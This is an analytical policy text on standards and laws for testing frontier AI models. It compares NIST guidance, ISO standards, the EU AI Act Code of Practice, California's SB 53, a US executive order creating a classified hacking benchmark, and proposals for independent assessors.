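Testers can choose among several detailed guides, but few laws require anyone to follow one. The EU and California have laws that cover some AI testing. The American federal government relies on an executive order and an agreement with six companies, and neither obliges a developer to submit a model. The table places the main documents on the four levels of standard: reporting, procedure, test content and pass marks.

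| Document | What it standardises | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Procedure and reporting for automated benchmarks | Anyone who tests language models | Voluntary |
| International Network's guide | Procedure and reporting for automated benchmarks | Third-party evaluators | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119 | Procedure for testing AI in general | Any tester | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
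| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Reporting and procedure | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Reporting | Large frontier developers | Binding |
| Executive Order 14409 | Test content and a threshold, for hacking only | Federal agencies and developers that take part | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
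| White House Accord | Company controls and outside audits, not the tests themselves | The six companies that signed | Voluntary |
| Companies' safety policies | Pass marks | The company that wrote the policy | Self-imposed, though SB 53 can hold a company to its own policy |

### Guidance for testers

CAISI released NIST AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST covers the statistics separately, in AI 800-3. AI 800-2 is voluntary and intended for technical staff at developers, at companies that use AI and at third-party evaluators. CAISI asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging, so it did not regard the list as settled. The International Network still cited the draft in July, when it published its own guide for third-party evaluators.

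NAAIMES asks evaluators to log everything the model and any automatic grader produced, and to record the model version, hosting company, exact test code and all settings. The American and Singaporean institutes used such logs to trace the 6.5-point gap between their GSM8K scores. Evaluators should also check an automatic grader against human judgements on a sample, and compare early results with published scores in case the hosting company is running a degraded version of the model. The glossary describes registering a test plan in advance as best practice.

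For many settings, however, evaluators following the guide need only document and justify their choice, so the guide standardises reporting more than procedure. Two laboratories could follow it faithfully and still publish results that are not comparable, because they chose different benchmarks, temperatures and numbers of runs.

It also excludes many of the tests that matter most for a release decision: tests of agents, safeguards and tendencies, uplift trials, and expert assessments. The Network notes, however, that many of the practices also suit agents. METR's time horizon and the laboratory trial with 153 novices would fall outside its scope. It also does not cover how to design new tests or interpret results. The Network does not say which steps an evaluator should put first when money is short, which most small evaluators will have to decide immediately.

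UK AISI wants to extend best practice to the period before a model is finished. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to mandate requirements. In September, the British prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

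Most shared tests are voluntary for developers, including the DualChem chemistry benchmark and AITE, NIST's programme of hidden tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases and will accept only a limited number of models and tasks in the first.

### What commenters asked NIST for

NIST is also drafting a general standard for testing AI, which it intends to pass on to formal standards bodies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the leading developers, commented on the outline. It compared a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. A standard can specify the program's tests in advance because it has one kind of input and a narrow range of outputs, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The forum therefore asked for separate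 guidance on general-purpose models that draws on practices documented in its own technical reports.

The argument for separate guidance is sound. But the forum's members are the companies whose models the standard would test, and guidance based mainly on their reports would largely recommend what they already do.

The forum also wants testers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is reasonable for a single release, but the result depends on the baseline. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the previous one, each could pass as a small addition, although together they would raise the chance by 20 points. A standard that uses marginal risk should therefore also require a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as a novice with web search alone.

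Eighteen civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), commented on AI 800-2. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks NIST to include monitoring after release and tests for discrimination. The alliance had tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race, and its manual checks found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The letter also warns that an evaluation stops working if the company that supplies the grading model withdraws it. A standard that names a commercial model as its grader would have the same weakness, so standards should require either a tested replacement or a grader whose weights the evaluator can keep.

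### Formal standards and accredited laboratories

Formal standards carry more weight than guidance because laws and contracts can refer to them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint AI committee, SC 42. Its 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibilities and assess risks. A company can be certified under it without any of its models passing a particular test. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and the committee has planned further parts, including one on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

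In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows a standard the European Commission has formally accepted is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. But the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not on general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same gap in AI risk standards more broadly, most of which date from before frontier models and assume narrower systems. It also warns that some frontier safety practices conflict with established risk management.

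Another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers the laboratory instead of the product. Laboratories that test drinking water or electrical goods use it to show their competence. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory's staff, equipment and records on site and approves it for specific methods. The laboratory has to show that each method suits its purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results, protect its impartiality, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can.

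The last requirement would be particularly useful for AI, because evaluators would have a regular reason to run round robins, which nobody seems to have done on a frontier model. A laboratory whose scores were consistently high or low would have to find out why. Accreditation would also help governments accept one another's results, because national accreditation bodies recognise each other through international agreements.

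But accreditation shows only that a laboratory can carry out a method. It does not show that the method measures the right thing. An accredited laboratory could measure a model's score on SWE-bench Verified precisely without noticing that some of the tasks are faulty. An approved method would also be hard to define for a test in which the evaluator has to keep improving the harness. Accreditation therefore suits automated benchmarks best, and perhaps also the fixed parts of an agent test, such as containment, logging and grading.

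Encryption products show both the strength and the weakness of this approach. American federal agencies generally have to buy encryption modules that an accredited laboratory has tested and a government programme has validated. Vendors can sell unvalidated modules to private customers, but many seek validation because they want government business. But validation has often taken more than a year. By then the vendor may have fixed security flaws in a newer version that is still waiting for approval, and the agency has to choose between the approved version and the safer one. An AI model would probably be out of date well before such a process ended.

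### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some testing compulsory for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models or appoint independent experts to do so.

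The Act thus requires developers to use standardised protocols, most of which nobody has written yet. Until a European standard exists, a developer can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

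NAAIMES reports that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test itself and does not come from a mistake such as a faulty grader, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. These requirements cover much of what a sound evaluation needs, and a developer that signs the Code has a legal reason to take them seriously.

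However, the appendix sets goals without specifying how close a developer must come to them. The British and American institutes' scores on SQuAD 2.0 were 9.4 points apart, and a developer and the Commission could easily disagree about whether such a gap breaks the reproducibility requirement. External validity is even harder to assess. OpenAI needed records of real use to discover that its models did worse in a test of respecting warnings than in real cases, and no such records exist for a model that nobody has used yet.

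The Code also expects developers to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may be able to use the second exception often. Each developer also sets its own acceptable level of risk, so the Code does not create a common pass mark.

### California and the companies' own rules

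California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a legally binding reporting standard. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though they do not have to use any. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size.

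California's law also requires a developer to follow its own framework, and companies have written the only pass marks in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such frameworks, generally built around thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a company promises extra security for any model that crosses its threshold and then releases such a model without it, the state can penalise the company.

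The same provision gives developers a reason to write vague rules. If a company promises to act when a model completes half of a named set of tasks, a breach is clear, but if it promises to act on "significant uplift", it can argue about what the words mean. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A reporting rule could reduce this problem by requiring every threshold to name the test, the rule for analysing the results and the score that would trigger it.

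Two other Californian bills dealt with who should check AI models. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would be a strong incentive to seek certification. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, they would probably prefer a lenient one, unless the attorney general checked the certifiers' work and withdrew approval from the lax ones. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about them. Enrolment would identify auditors to the public but would not show whether they were competent.

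### A secret test for hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The other agencies help design the process and advise on the result, but the director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

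A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners" that the government helps to choose, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The full 30 days include at least 20 working days, which AEF-1 describes as often the minimum for an independent evaluation. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement. A model above the threshold can still go on sale, because the threshold only triggers closer examination.

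Some lawyers expect the arrangement to become less voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advises developers to consider leaving time for government access in their release plans. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Agencies could, for example, prefer to buy from developers that take part.

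IAPS pointed out that the order left open how the government would decide which systems qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for a definition. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks about the next steps were under way. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it.

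### Author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The developer may lose a month if the test exaggerates a model's ability, and the extra review never happens if the test underestimates it. The NSA also has a stake in the result, because it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers and could use a model that is good at hacking.

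There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Publishing them could contaminate models' training data, and tasks based on unfixed weaknesses in real systems would also help attackers. Keeping the threshold secret has some value too, because a developer that knew it could aim for a score just below it.

But these reasons do not justify hiding everything. A classified test probably contains errors, as FrontierMath did even after expert checks, and far fewer people can look for them. Encryption offers a closer precedent. In 2006, NIST published a random-number generator that the NSA had helped to write. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output, and NIST eventually withdrew it. Outsiders could find the weakness only because NIST had published the design. In the 1970s, the NSA had helped to keep secret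 the reasons for part of another encryption standard. That part later turned out to protect against an attack that was not yet publicly known, so unexplained choices may be good ones, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Using them would add time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because they already work under government contracts. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would make it harder to hand out early access as a favour.

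The proposal would make the assessors independent of the developers but not entirely of the government, since the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres. The assessors would be good at finding technical mistakes but less able to resist political pressure. The government could reduce that problem by publishing facts that don't reveal any tasks, such as the number of tasks, the budget and harness, the share of tasks that reviewers found faulty, and the scores of a few old public models with their uncertainty. Outsiders could then judge whether the test is large enough to support a decision.

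### Promises, purchases and access

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its greater weakness is that it gives auditors no common standard for testing. One auditor might rerun a developer's dangerous-capability tests while another checks only that a different developer has a written policy, and both developers could report that they had complied with the accord.

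The government could use its contracts to make a standard binding on suppliers. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies. The clause would give the government the right to evaluate AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". CAISI is also helping the GSA select and interpret benchmarks. This route is quicker than legislation because a developer that refuses loses the sale. But it covers only products the government wants to buy, and the buyer can add political demands to technical ones.

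Britain's experience shows the weakness of voluntary access. UK AISI tests models under agreements with developers and has no legal right to test them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* recounts a September 2026 Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume permanent access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

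Narayan had already declined to rule out a legal requirement for testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), but the changes he announced in October deal with incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the government will amend a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses can be reported and reviewed. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British rules, including legal powers to obtain models, independent verification of safety claims, evidence before release and the power to stop a developer.

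A British law could require evidence before a model goes on sale in Britain. It would be much harder to force an American company to hand over an unreleased model, especially if the American government objected. The company could also delay its British launch, leaving British users without a product that attackers elsewhere could still use.

### Whether to act now or wait

The case for waiting is that testing methods are still poor and change quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes its account of capability assessments as a snapshot, and its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety relatively immature. If a law in 2025 had required every coding model to be tested on SWE-bench Verified, developers would still have had to report the scores after OpenAI found faulty tasks in the benchmark. Tests run with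 a legally fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens would have greatly understated what the leading models could do on UK AISI's hacking tasks.

Formal procedures make it even harder to keep tests up to date. ISO projects can take three years. If the time horizons METR measures kept growing sixfold every nine months, they would grow about 1,300-fold in that time. The pace may not last, but even much slower growth would leave a fixed set of tasks far too easy. When an American federal regulation incorporates a standard, it normally adopts one particular edition, so a better edition has no legal effect until the agency changes the regulation. Companies and auditors that have invested in the old method may oppose the change.

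Waiting also has drawbacks, because developers keep releasing models in the meantime under rules they wrote themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only the twelve companies on METR's list had published one. Each new generation of models also creates new problems for testers, so a government that waits for the science to be settled may wait indefinitely.

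The two sides disagree less if each level of standard is considered separately. A duty to publish the model version, harness, budget, number of runs and treatment of cheating could start now, and would still be useful after the tests became obsolete. A common pass mark is the riskiest standard to set early, because a poor test could clear a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

Procedure lies between the two, and lawmakers could put the duties in law while leaving a technical body to set the numbers. The law would require developers to repeat runs, report uncertainty, use a budget large enough for the stated danger and submit a plan in advance. The technical body would review its numbers at least once a year. Each approved benchmark would expire after a fixed time unless the body had rechecked it for faulty tasks and found that the best models did not yet solve nearly all of it. If there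 were no approved benchmark, a developer would have to justify its own test to the regulator, so a benchmark's expiry would not exempt developers from testing.

Such a body would have a good deal of power, and the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the companies that build them. Lawmakers would have to pay independent members enough to do the work, require the body to publish its reasons for each change, and stop developers from holding a majority.
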